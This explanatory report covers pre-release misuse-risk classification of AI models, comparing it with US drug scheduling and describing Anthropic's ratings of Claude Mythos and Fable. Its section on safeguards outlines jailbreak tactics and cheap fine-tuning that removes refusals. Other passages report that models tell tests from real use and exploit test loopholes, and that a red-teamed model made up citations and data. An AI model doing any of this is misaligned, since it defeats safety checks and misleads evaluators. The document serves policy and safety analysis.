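# Classifying AI Models by Misuse Risk Before Release

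## What it means to classify a model before release

Classifying an AI model by misuse risk means assigning it a risk class based on how much it could help someone do serious harm. The class determines who may use the model and on what terms. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are general-purpose systems roughly as capable as the best that exist at the time. They write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Companies build nearly all of them, and until recently those companies alone decided when to release a model and to whom.

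### Capabilities, weights and safeguards

The first difficulty in classifying a model is that some capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. A model that finds flaws in software can help a company repair them or a thief exploit them, and both may type the same request. The same problem arises in biology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis by more than a hundred experts, gives the example of a user who asks about the weak points of national plans against biological attack. The answer could be useful to either a teacher or an attacker.

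A trained model is stored as a file of weights, the numbers that determine what output the model produces for a given input. A frontier model has billions of them. Anyone with the file and enough computers can both run the model and alter it. People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on new data to change its weights. Most fine-tuning has an innocent purpose, such as teaching a model a hospital's terminology.

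Safeguards are measures to stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. Some are in the model's weights, because developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Others run separately on the developer's computers. A safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system, screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones, while other software monitors accounts for patterns of abuse. Users can still get past these safeguards with prompts called jailbreaks. They may write in cipher or in a language rare in the training data, or split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions. Bengio and colleagues describe a crowd-sourced effort that gathered over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They report that the success rate of such attacks has been falling but remains fairly high.

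Fine-tuning can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals altogether. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite researchers who spent under $200 on computing to undo the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published.

How much a model's ability matters depends on what people could do without it. Uplift is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools, such as search engines, textbooks and older models. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. The most direct way to measure uplift is an uplift study, in which people attempt a task with the model's help and testers compare the results with what people achieve without it. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, describes a study design in which novices use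 a model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure and physical measurements show whether the procedure worked. The institute, a Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also warned against concluding too much from a model's abilities alone. An attacker may still need materials, equipment and a means of distribution, and controls on those may matter more.

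Such tests are often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The companies released the models anyway, with additional safeguards.

### Four forms of release

Release methods fall on a spectrum, but four cover most cases. They differ in what the developer can still see, change and withdraw.

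When a model is restricted to internal use, only the developer's own staff can use it. The developer can log every exchange, and can retrain the model or switch it off without disrupting customers. The model could still be stolen, or misused by dishonest employees. The U.S. AI Safety Institute suggested that, for a sufficiently dangerous model, a developer might give access to only some of its staff or require several employees to be present before anyone can use it.

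Trusted access lets vetted people or organisations outside the company use the model. Users send requests over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's or a partner's computers, which is called hosted access. The developer knows who the users are and can record what they do. It can also change the safeguards for everyone at once or cut off a single organisation. This form suits a model with strong hacking skills, because security professionals can use it to repair flaws before a wider public gets access.

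General hosted access extends the same arrangement to anyone with an account. According to Toh and Jain, the developer can still monitor use, limit the rate of requests, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model. But it knows much less about the users. Where another company has built the model into its own product, the developer may see the requests and have little idea what they are for.

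Some hosts also let customers fine-tune a model, which makes hosted models more like those with published weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), which argues against restricting open models, notes that researchers broke the safety training of hosted OpenAI models with as few as ten examples, for less than $0.20. The objection is valid but limited, because the host can detect such a customer and close the account, as Toh and Jain observe, and it can also stop offering fine-tuning. A developer can't do either once someone has downloaded the weights.

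When a developer releases a model with open weights, anyone may download it, and the developer can't see how the copies are used or change them. Whoever runs a copy can leave out the external filters and fine-tune the model to remove its refusals. The developer can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to adopt it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written at the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, stresses that a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never reverse an open release. Most users don't need much skill to misuse an open model, since one competent team can strip the safeguards and upload the result for everybody else. The largest models do need expensive computers, and for those Tse and colleagues expect the risk to lie mainly with well-resourced groups.

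Still, publishing weights has benefits. A ministry or a hospital can run the model without sending its data elsewhere. Independent researchers can study the model's internals, and speakers of small languages can adapt it to their needs without waiting for a company to do it. A blanket ban on open weights would lose these benefits even for harmless models, which is a large part of the case for classifying models by risk first.

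### Before release, at release, after release

Before release, testers measure what the model can do, ideally several times during training. If the results are bad, the developer can still retrain the model, delay it or release it more narrowly. But the evidence is weakest at this stage, because nobody has yet watched the model in ordinary use and testers have less time than attackers will have. A newer problem, according to Bengio and colleagues, is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. The U.S. AI Safety Institute advised developers to leave a margin of safety for what attackers would learn later, and a wider one where the harm would be severe or the measurements uncertain.

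Classifying a model at release means classifying it together with its safeguards and the form in which people get it. The same weights can therefore be released in two risk classes, as they were with Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Claude Fable. An open-weight model has to be classified on its weights alone, since a downloader can discard the rest. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for worst-case assessment, which means studying the harm an open-weight model could do after malicious fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues argue that capability thresholds, the stated levels of dangerous ability at which a model enters a higher class, should be lower for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

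*After release*, the evidence improves as developers learn of real abuse, new jailbreaks, and tools that make an old model more capable than it was when tested. The developer of a hosted model can move it to a stricter class and enforce the change the same day. For an open-weight model, the new class is little more than a warning, because copies already downloaded can't be recalled. Tse and colleagues think the response then has to come from others: sites that distribute models can check who is downloading, and developers can share warnings about misuse. So the case for classifying early is strongest for open-weight models, even though early evidence is the weakest kind.

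### What follows from a class

A risk class does not prevent misuse by itself. If a developer publishes the weights of a model it has rated high-risk, the rating may serve mainly to advertise the model to people who want to misuse it. Tse and colleagues avoid this by tying each class to a release decision. In their green zone, the developer may publish the weights. In the yellow zone, it restricts or staggers the release, for instance by hosting the model while it studies whether to publish the weights. In the red zone, it suspends the release.

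Toh and Jain compare who could assign a model's class. Developers can rate their own models quickly, but nobody independent checks the result. Legislators can write thresholds into law, which carries authority but is slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent testing body that certifies each rating against published criteria.

In a hypothetical example, a developer rates a model named Alder separately for hacking, biology and chemistry, from class 1 to class 4. Class 1 permits open weights, class 2 general hosted access, class 3 trusted access and class 4 internal use only. Testers rate Alder twice, once without safeguards and once with the safeguards of a hosted service.

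| | Alder without safeguards | Alder hosted, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 3 | 2 |
| Biology | 2 | 1 |
| Chemistry | 1 | 1 |
| Highest rating | 3 | 2 |
| Widest release allowed | Trusted access | General hosted access |

A model's highest rating determines its classification. Toh and Jain use the same rule in their own scheme, assigning a system the highest tier that any of their criteria indicates. Averaging the ratings would work badly. Without safeguards, Alder averages (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2, so the bare model would be released to the general public because its low chemistry rating pulls the average down. But an attacker picks the ability that suits the attack, so Alder's weakness in chemistry doesn't make it less dangerous to software.

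The rule can restrict access even for class 1 work. For example, a chemist who wants the bare model for such work must apply for trusted access because the model has a hacking skill she will never use. Once safeguards bring the hosted version down to class 2, she can use it like anyone else. The developer still may not publish the weights, because anyone who downloads them gets the bare model.

Suppose that three months later someone discovers a jailbreak that reliably gets past the safeguards on hacking. The hosted version's rating goes back to 3, and the developer withdraws general access until it has fixed the fault. If the developer had published the weights instead, it could still re-rate Alder, but doing so would not change any copy of the model.

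### Origins in US policy

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) was an early official attempt to single out models by their potential for misuse. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), trained on broad data and applicable in many contexts, that performed at a high level on tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were giving non-experts substantially easier access to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

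The drafters also included any model that "could be easily modified" to reach that level, and they counted models even when developers had already added safeguards. In the invented example, they classified by the left-hand column. The same reasoning appears in the later argument about open weights, where a model's risk depends on the most dangerous version someone could make from the file.

The label had few consequences. President Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to make developers report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. The reporting rules did not require anyone to delay or withhold a model. Until the Secretary set the technical conditions, developers had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences.

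The label was also hard to apply. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a set of comments by Schuett, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, estimated that at least 180 published models already met the criteria for size and training method. It was debatable whether any of them performed at a "high level" on dangerous tasks. The researchers thought that few if any posed serious risks, and feared that companies would err on the side of caution. They suggested that the government specify some models that clearly qualify, such as those above a set capability threshold.

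Their comments concerned NIST AI 800-1, a companion guideline to the order from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which housed the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The AI Safety Institute's first draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), left developers to classify their own models. Each developer was to list the ways attackers might misuse its model, decide what level of risk it considered unacceptable for each, and bring the risk under control before deployment. In the second draft, the institute replaced the step of naming an unacceptable level with a looser one, matching safeguards to the model's expected abilities. It also advised developers to consider offering a model through hosted access before publishing its weights, because there are few ways to reverse publication.

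The guideline was voluntary throughout. NIST announced the second draft on 15 January 2025 in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which emphasised marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what existing tools already allow) and presented the advice as usable by open-weight developers too. Five days later President Trump took office and revoked Executive Order 14110. The comment period ran until 15 March, and no final version appears to have followed.

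## How drug scheduling works and where the comparison with AI fails

The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts controlled drugs into five risk classes, called schedules, which determine who may make, sell, prescribe and hold each drug. Many of these drugs are dual-use. Fentanyl, for example, relieves pain in hospitals but also kills people who buy it on the street. Congress therefore had to decide who assigns a drug to a class, on what evidence, and with what consequences. The same questions remain open for AI models. But much of the Act depends on drugs being physical goods, whereas a model is a file.

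### Five schedules and eight factors

Congress wrote the first lists and gave the Attorney General the power to revise them. Before placing a drug in a schedule, the Attorney General must normally make three findings, which differ by schedule. The findings set out in the U.S. Code are, in simplified form, as follows.

| Schedule | Potential for abuse | Accepted medical use | Safety or dependence | Examples |
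|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | None | No accepted safety, even under medical supervision | Heroin, LSD |
| II | High | Yes, sometimes with severe restrictions | May cause severe dependence | Fentanyl, methadone |
| III | Lower than I and II | Yes | Moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine, anabolic steroids |
| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited compared with III | Phenobarbital |
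| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited compared with IV | Weak codeine mixtures |

A drug's schedule depends on its benefit as well as its harm. Heroin and fentanyl both have a high potential for abuse, but fentanyl is in Schedule II because doctors use it. The testers of the hypothetical model Alder rated only harm, so its usefulness did not affect its class. Because scheduling combines benefit and harm, a drug with a low potential for abuse and no accepted medical use fits none of the five schedules. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which exercises the Attorney General's scheduling powers, insists that every controlled drug without an accepted medical use belongs in Schedule I. Kreit (2026) notes in *How Marijuana Rescheduling Could Transform the Controlled Substances Act* that the law professor Robert Mikos has criticised that position.

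To reach the findings, the Attorney General considers eight factors, which Congress listed in what is now the U.S. Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2024):

1. the drug's actual or relative potential for abuse
2. the scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect
3. the state of scientific knowledge about it
4. its history and current pattern of abuse
5. the scope, duration and significance of that abuse
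6. the risk to public health
7. the dependence it can cause
8. whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled substance, meaning a chemical from which someone can make that substance directly

The fourth and fifth factors depend on a record of abuse, so they suit a drug that people already buy on the street better than one that nobody has sold yet.

Before starting ordinary scheduling proceedings, the Attorney General must ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation and a recommended schedule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which is part of HHS, does most of this work. HHS's conclusions bind the Attorney General on scientific and medical matters, and if HHS recommends leaving a drug uncontrolled, the Attorney General may not control it. Congress thus assigned drug evaluation and law enforcement to separate departments. Marks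 argues in *Separation of Drug Scheduling Powers* that agencies and courts have since misallocated authority between the two.

Recent decisions show little open conflict between the DEA and HHS. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 208 substances on which the DEA acted between 2020 and 2025. The law required an HHS evaluation for 95 of them. By the end of 2025, 84 of those had reached a final decision, and the DEA had sided with HHS every time, according to High Times' *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*. The DEA may defer to HHS's scientists, or the agencies may settle their differences before putting anything in writing.

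### What a schedule triggers

Businesses that import, export, manufacture or distribute controlled drugs and health professionals who prescribe them must register with the DEA, as the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026) explains. Registrants keep records of the drugs they receive and pass on, and they may generally supply them only to one another or to patients with prescriptions. Doctors can't prescribe Schedule I drugs, so the lawful use of those drugs is almost entirely limited to approved research.

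For drugs in Schedules I and II, the DEA also sets yearly production quotas. GAO's *Controlled Substances* (2015) found that the DEA had missed its own deadlines for answering manufacturers' quota applications in every year from 2001 to 2014.

Punishment depends on which rules someone breaks. According to *The Controlled Substances Act (CSA)*, a Congressional Research Service legal overview for Congress, violations of the registration rules are generally not crimes, though serious ones can lead to fines and short prison sentences. Trafficking can bring large fines and long sentences.

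Drug scheduling relies on bookkeeping. If a wholesaler receives 100 kg of a drug and delivers 80 kg, an inspector expects to find 20 kg on the shelf, and a shortfall points to theft or illegal sale. This works because removing any of the drug reduces the stock that remains.

### New medicines, street drugs and lookalikes

A new medicine gets its schedule around the time of approval. When a company applies to sell a drug that stimulates or depresses the nervous system or causes hallucinations, the FDA looks at whether people are likely to abuse it. The evidence often includes a trial in which experienced recreational users take the new drug, a placebo and a familiar drug of abuse without knowing which is which, and rate how much they like each. Like an uplift study, the trial compares the new product with something already available.

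If the drug appears to have a potential for abuse, HHS must tell the Attorney General. When HHS recommends Schedule II, III, IV or V, the Attorney General has 90 days from the recommendation or the drug's approval, whichever comes later, to issue an interim rule that takes effect immediately. Congress added this deadline in 2015. This is the procedure in the Act most like classifying a model before release, because the drug is not yet on the market.

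Officials learn of street drugs only after people have started taking them. The Attorney General can then use temporary scheduling, which puts a substance straight into Schedule I to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". Officials need to consider only the pattern of abuse, its scope and the risk to public health. HHS may comment but cannot veto the order. The Attorney General gives 30 days' notice. The order lasts two years and can be extended for a third, and no court may review it.

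The DEA used this power on 26 July 2023 against five designer benzodiazepines, sedatives in the same family as Valium. It extended the order on 25 July 2025, a day before the two-year order expired. On 1 July 2026 it announced that it would temporarily schedule 7-OH, a chemical found in the kratom plant, and three related substances. The plan exempts the plant as long as the concentration of 7-OH stays below set thresholds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Temporary Control of 7-Hydroxymitragynine (7-OH) and Related Substances* (2026).

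Even this faster route starts late. GAO reported in February 2026 that forensic laboratories lacked the staff and time to analyse new street drugs, and that police did not always share current information with hospitals and medical examiners.

Listing substances by name also encourages chemists to alter a molecule slightly and sell the result as legal. Congress responded with a rule on analogues. According to the DEA's *Drug Scheduling*, prosecutors may treat an unlisted substance as a Schedule I drug if sellers intend it for human consumption and it is substantially similar, in structure or effect, to a drug in Schedule I or II. A label such as "not for human consumption" is not enough to prove that the seller intended another use. Under the U.S. Code, a court can also consider the marketing, whether the price makes sense for the product's supposed purpose, and what the seller knew.

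Prosecutors have to argue case by case that a drug is similar to a controlled one, usually after people have taken it. In 2018 the DEA took a broader approach to fentanyl, temporarily scheduling a family of related molecules by describing their structure instead of naming each one. Congress extended the order several times, as the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Scheduling of Controlled Substances* recounts, and made the control permanent in July 2025.

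### Marijuana's long stay in Schedule I

Congress put marijuana in Schedule I in 1970, along with heroin. A reform group petitioned to reschedule it in 1972, and the case lasted 22 years and produced four federal appeals court opinions before the DEA's refusal stood. By 2015 the head of the DEA was publicly conceding that heroin is clearly more dangerous, but marijuana remained in Schedule I.

Kreit traces the deadlock to the phrase "currently accepted medical use", which Congress never defined. The DEA decided that a drug meets this standard only if it passes five tests, the first being that its chemistry is known and reproducible. Marijuana fails the first test because its chemistry varies from strain to strain. The agency also wanted the kind of randomised controlled trials that companies run to get a medicine approved, which are very expensive.

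Its reading of "potential for abuse" was odder, because it gave great weight to how many people take a drug on their own initiative. It therefore cited marijuana's popularity as evidence of danger.

In October 2022 President Biden ordered a review of marijuana's scheduling. Instead of applying the DEA's tests, HHS asked whether licensed practitioners were already using marijuana as medicine under state law, and whether credible science supported at least one such use. On that basis it recommended Schedule III in August 2023. The test had changed more than the evidence about marijuana had. The Department of Justice (2024) then advised that a drug treaty the United States has joined did not prevent the move to Schedule III, provided that the DEA added some restrictions. In May 2024 Attorney General Merrick Garland proposed the move himself, without the DEA's endorsement.

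A proposal still needs a hearing if interested parties ask for one. The DEA's judge cancelled the marijuana hearing planned for January 2025. In December 2025 President Trump told the Attorney General to finish rescheduling marijuana quickly. In April 2026 Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche immediately moved marijuana in FDA-approved products or under a state medical licence to Schedule III. All other marijuana stayed in Schedule I, so the drug's schedule now depends on who supplies it.

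A new hearing on the rest ran for eleven days and ended in July. The DEA had admitted seven outside parties, all opposed to the change. At least some supporters who wanted to take part did not count as "interested", because the rule would not harm them. On 23 September GAO published the audit with the count of 84 decisions. It also found that neither the DEA nor the FDA had comprehensive written procedures for scheduling, more than half a century after the Act took effect. GAO recommended, among other things, that the FDA write down how its staff should compare one drug's potential for abuse with another's, according to National Law Review's *Marijuana Rescheduling Temporarily Paused* (2026).

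Three opponents used the audit to halt the case. The judge paused it on 29 September, and on 22 October he admitted the audit but refused to hear new testimony about it, according to *DEA Judge Will Not Reopen Marijuana Rescheduling Hearing* (Capriel, 2026). *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (Angell, 2026) reported on 6 November that the parties had filed their final briefs and were waiting for the judge's decision. That decision is only a recommendation. The parties can object to it, the head of the DEA must review it, and the losers can sue.

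On 25 November, opponents also asked a federal appeals court in Washington to reverse April's partial rescheduling of marijuana (Reisman, 2026, *Anti-Pot Coalition Says DOJ's Rescheduling Is Fatally Flawed*). The same day, the court temporarily suspended new DEA rules that medical marijuana businesses had called ruinous (Reisman, 2026, *DC Circ. Pauses DEA Medical Marijuana Guidance*). The DEA had meanwhile approved 900 registrations in seven states with purely medical programmes and moved to refuse applicants in six states and the capital, where programmes combine medical and recreational sales. The Legal 500's *Recent DEA Rescheduling Policies That Seem To Mar Earlier Marijuana Gains* (2026) suggests that applicants in the other 18 combined programmes may also be refused.

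Marijuana is an extreme case because few drugs have as many users or are as politically contested, but a popular AI model would resemble it in both respects. The model would also fail the DEA's first test, because models vary between versions as marijuana does between strains.

### Seizing a shipment and deleting a file

A trafficker needs chemicals, a laboratory or farm, and transport for every new batch. Police can intervene at any of these points, and each adds to the price. A developer also needs a long supply chain of chips, electricity and skilled staff to train a frontier model, but only once per model. Copying the weights afterwards costs almost nothing. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each is a one-terabyte file, which can be transferred in a little over two hours over a connection of one gigabit per second.

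Suppose the police seize 900 kg of a 1,000 kg drug shipment. At a tenth of a gram per dose, nine million of ten million doses never reach buyers. The traffickers can replace them only by making or buying another 900 kg.

Now suppose that 1,000 people hold a copy of a weights file and the authorities delete 900 of the copies. The other 100 people still have the entire model, which works as well as before. If the number of copies then doubles every day, it goes from 100 to 200, 400, 800 and 1,600, so it passes the old total on the fourth day. In general, after someone deletes a fraction f of the copies, the number of doublings needed to restore them is

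log₂(1 / (1 − f)).

That gives about 3.3 doublings for 90%, 6.6 for 99%, and 10 for 99.9%. Each tenfold improvement in enforcement adds about three days.

The number of copies hardly matters to a would-be user, who needs only one. If the authorities have an independent 90% chance of deleting each of n copies, they remove the model completely with probability 0.9ⁿ.

| Copies in existence | Chance of deleting all of them |
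|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 20 | 12% |
| 100 | 0.003% |

The assumption of equal chances is generous because copies on private disks are harder to find than copies on public websites, so the last few would be the hardest to delete. Taking a model off the main download sites still has some value, since a careless or unskilled attacker may not look any further. But recovering a stolen file is realistic only while a handful of people have it, and many more will have it within hours of publication.

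The comparison also fails for inventory records. Someone who steals a model's weights copies them and leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing. Developers have to rely on computer security instead and monitor who reads the file and how much data leaves their network.

### A product that changes after its rating

Morphine remains the same molecule after officials schedule it, even if they learn more about it. An AI model, however, can change after it is rated, through fine-tuning, new tools or a newly found jailbreak.

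Drug law has some near equivalents to an open-weight model whose trained refusals can be removed. In a 2000 law on the sedative GHB, Congress noted that the body quickly converts certain common industrial chemicals into the drug. A person could therefore get the effects of a controlled substance by swallowing a solvent with legitimate uses, much as a user can remove a model's refusals with one round of fine-tuning.

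Some drugs have a chemical counterpart to a model's safeguards. In the original lists, Congress put diphenoxylate, an opioid that treats diarrhoea, in Schedule II, but put a mixture of a small dose with a little atropine, which makes large doses unpleasant, in Schedule V. It rated the product with its deterrent, just as testers rate a hosted model with its safeguards. The comparison fails for open-weight models because one person can remove the refusals once for everybody, while an abuser who wants the pure opioid must separate the ingredients again for every batch.

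The analogue rule transfers poorly to AI models. Similar structure in two molecules is some guide to similar effect, but two models with unrelated weights may have the same hacking skill, and a small change to one of them may add or remove a dangerous ability. A rule for models would have to be based on tests of what each version can do. Regulators could still presume that a model derived from a high-risk one is also high-risk until its maker shows otherwise.

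The comparison also fails because a frontier model has more uses than a medicine. A medicine usually has a few accepted uses, and doctors can often prescribe something else if the law bans it. A frontier model may draft contracts, repair software and help chemists, so restricting it because of one ability also affects people who use it for other things, like the chemist who had to apply for access to Alder. A host can reduce this problem by blocking only certain requests, while a pharmacist has no similar control over how a pill is used. A publisher of open weights can't block requests either, so it must release all of the model's abilities or none.

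A model's risk rating also goes out of date faster than a drug's. Heroin is no less dangerous because fentanyl exists, but a model's uplift depends on what else people can get, so it shrinks as other models catch up. Downloadable models such as Kimi K3 tend to follow the leading closed ones within months. A temporary scheduling order for a drug can last three years. By the end of that time, a model that was at the frontier when it was rated would probably add little to what anyone could download. If its class took as long to revise as marijuana's, the restriction would protect no one for most of the time it was in force.

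### Hosted models, scarce computers and published recipes

These differences apply mostly to models with open weights. With hosted access, a developer has more control over supply than a pharmacist does, because the customer never possesses the model. The developer can also withdraw a model from everyone at once, as happened in the recall of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Registration and record-keeping therefore make sense for hosted models, and trusted access already resembles these controls, though only while the weights stay secret.

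Some control remains even after a large model is published, because the computers needed to run it are scarce. The trillion-parameter model above needs about a terabyte of fast memory, which takes 13 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each, or about 16 with room for working data. At an illustrative rent of $3 an hour per chip, 16 chips cost $48 an hour, or $1,152 a day. A teenager can't run the model on a laptop, but a criminal group can rent the chips. Companies that rent out chips could check their customers as pharmacists check prescriptions, though they would often see only that someone was running a model, not what for. The barrier is lower for small models, and it falls for large ones whenever engineers find a way to run them on fewer chips.

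Police can enforce drug laws even though recipes for drugs circulate as freely as files and can't be seized, because anyone following a recipe still needs ingredients, equipment and some skill, and the police can look for all three. Model weights are closer to the finished product, at least for hacking, where an attacker needs little besides computers. In biology and chemistry, the model's answer is itself a kind of recipe, so controls on precursors are a better guide there than controls on the drug itself. The Act allows precursor controls even without the usual findings.

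Physical control has not worked especially well either. Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, point to more than a million overdose deaths and tens of millions of arrests under the Act. They argue that bans on psychoactive drugs tend to backfire because users keep buying whatever the price, which enriches illegal sellers and makes the product more dangerous. This applies only partly to AI. Most people who use a powerful model for ordinary work would accept a safer one of similar quality, and nobody is physically dependent on a particular model. Would-be attackers are harder to deter, but there are far fewer of them than drug users. However, a few attackers with one surviving copy of a model may be able to do great damage, whereas harm from a drug grows roughly with the amount sold.

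### What carries over

The scheduling process for new medicines is the most applicable to AI, because officials assess the product before release and have a deadline for acting on the result. The 90-day deadline would be a long delay for a frontier model, but some fixed limit would stop a slow agency from effectively banning a model by delaying its decision. Temporary scheduling is a useful precedent for emergencies because officials can act on narrow evidence, and the restriction expires unless they build a fuller case. Its exemption from judicial review is harder to defend, and its two-year term would be much too long for AI models.

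The marijuana dispute suggests that the tests should be settled before the first contested decision. Congress left the key terms undefined, and HHS recommended a different schedule for marijuana in 2023 once it stopped applying the DEA's tests. For AI models, the equivalent would be to publish what counts as uplift, which tests measure it, and what score moves a model up or down a class. A model's number of users should not count as evidence of dangerous ability, though it does affect how much harm a flaw could do.

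A risk class should also allow the research that might change it. Schedule I restricts studies of a drug, which makes it harder to collect the evidence of medical use that would move the drug out of Schedule I. Limiting a model to its developer's staff causes the same problem, because outsiders can't show that the developer has rated it too strictly or too leniently. Giving vetted researchers access would help reveal either error.

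Separating the scientists from the enforcers is also worth copying, but it won't settle every dispute. Lawrence and Pozen warn that drug companies have strong incentives to manipulate regulators and markets, and that experts can't resolve disagreements about values. AI developers also pay for many of the tests on which their sales depend. Independent testers can measure how much a model helps a novice in a laboratory, but deciding how much added risk the public should accept in return for cheaper medicines or freer research is a political choice. Lawrence and Pozen would open such choices in drug policy to researchers, prescribers and users, most of whom had no part in the marijuana hearing.

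## Claude Mythos and Fable: one model released in two risk classes

In 2026, Anthropic did almost all the work of rating its most powerful Claude models itself, whereas US drug law divides the work of rating a new medicine among its maker, the FDA and the Attorney General. Anthropic chose the tests, judged the results and decided who would get access. It also put the same model weights in two risk classes.

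### From Project Glasswing to a public release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in a new tier above Opus, previously its top tier. A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic considered the model so disruptive that no existing safeguards were adequate. So it offered the model only through Project Glasswing, a trusted-access programme that let organisations defending important software repair their own code first. Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model* listed Apple and NVIDIA among the partners, and TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026) put the total at about 150.

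Nine weeks later Anthropic released a stronger model to everyone. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic had built safeguards that it now considered strong enough. It had not lowered its estimate of how dangerous such models were. The public version, Fable, and the restricted version, Mythos, use the same weights.

| Date in 2026 | Public version | Restricted version | Who could use the restricted version |
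|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | None | Mythos Preview | Project Glasswing partners |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Glasswing partners at first |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Mythos 5.1 | Vetted people and organisations |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | Mythos 5.2 | Organisations in two verification programmes, for cybersecurity and life sciences |

Anthropic has kept to this arrangement except for an interruption in June, when a US export-control order shut down both models. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) still describes the two as one model with different safeguards.

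The division is slightly more complicated than the two names suggest, because safeguards can be lifted separately for different kinds of misuse. Glasswing partners got Mythos 5 without its hacking safeguards. For biologists, Anthropic planned a version without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the hacking safeguards still on. Similarly, a host of the invented model Alder can lift the safeguards in one row of the table and leave the other rows unchanged. A vaccine researcher then gets help with proteins but no extra help with breaking into computers.

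### The CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds

Anthropic rates its models under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules it wrote for itself. The policy has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known kind of weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. A model reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whose scarcity is now the main obstacle to developing new weapons. A well-resourced team could then do work that would otherwise require recruiting one of them.

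Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows how the company applied both. For CB-1, it ran three kinds of automated test on an earlier version of the model that it had trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. It set a threshold for a notable result on each test.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Anthropic's mark |
|---|---|---|
| Two long tasks in planning how to acquire a pathogen | 0.77 and 0.91 | Above 0.80 |
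| Virology questions with images | 0.56 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that gets past the screening of gene-synthesis companies | Workable designs for 2 of 10 pathogens | 10 of 10 |

These results are mixed, and Anthropic concedes that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1. It still treated Mythos 5 as a CB-1 model because it had been unable to rule out CB-1 for earlier, weaker models and would have needed compelling evidence to rate this one lower. The rating came with safety classifiers that block weapons-related requests, rewards for people who report jailbreaks, and protection of the weights against theft.

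### The evidence for and against CB-2

CB-2 was much harder to judge. One automated test came from Dyno Therapeutics, a company that designs viral shells for gene therapy. Dyno gave Mythos 5 measurements of some RNA sequences and asked it to predict the measurements of others and to design better ones. Dyno had given the same task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Averaged over eight attempts, Mythos 5's predictions were more accurate than those of 90% of the people, and one of its designs beat the best human's. Dyno had never published the sequences, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers.

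Anthropic also relied on red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model and rate what they get. Several said the model had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant. But they also found that it made up citations and data, chose elaborate designs over simpler ones that were more likely to work, and carried out plans after detecting flaws in them.

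Uplift trials come closest to measuring what the threshold covers. In the chemistry trial, seven chemists with doctorates worked with the model and three had only the internet. The chemists with the model did better, and Anthropic rated the overall uplift as moderate. With only three people in the control group, one unusually weak or strong chemist could change the comparison considerably. In a biology trial, five teams of three used the model to plan a catastrophic attack on paper. Most reported moderate to high uplift at most steps, but reviewers found critical gaps in every plan.

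The strongest sign of CB-2 came from an exercise with a harmless aim. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to devise a plan to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

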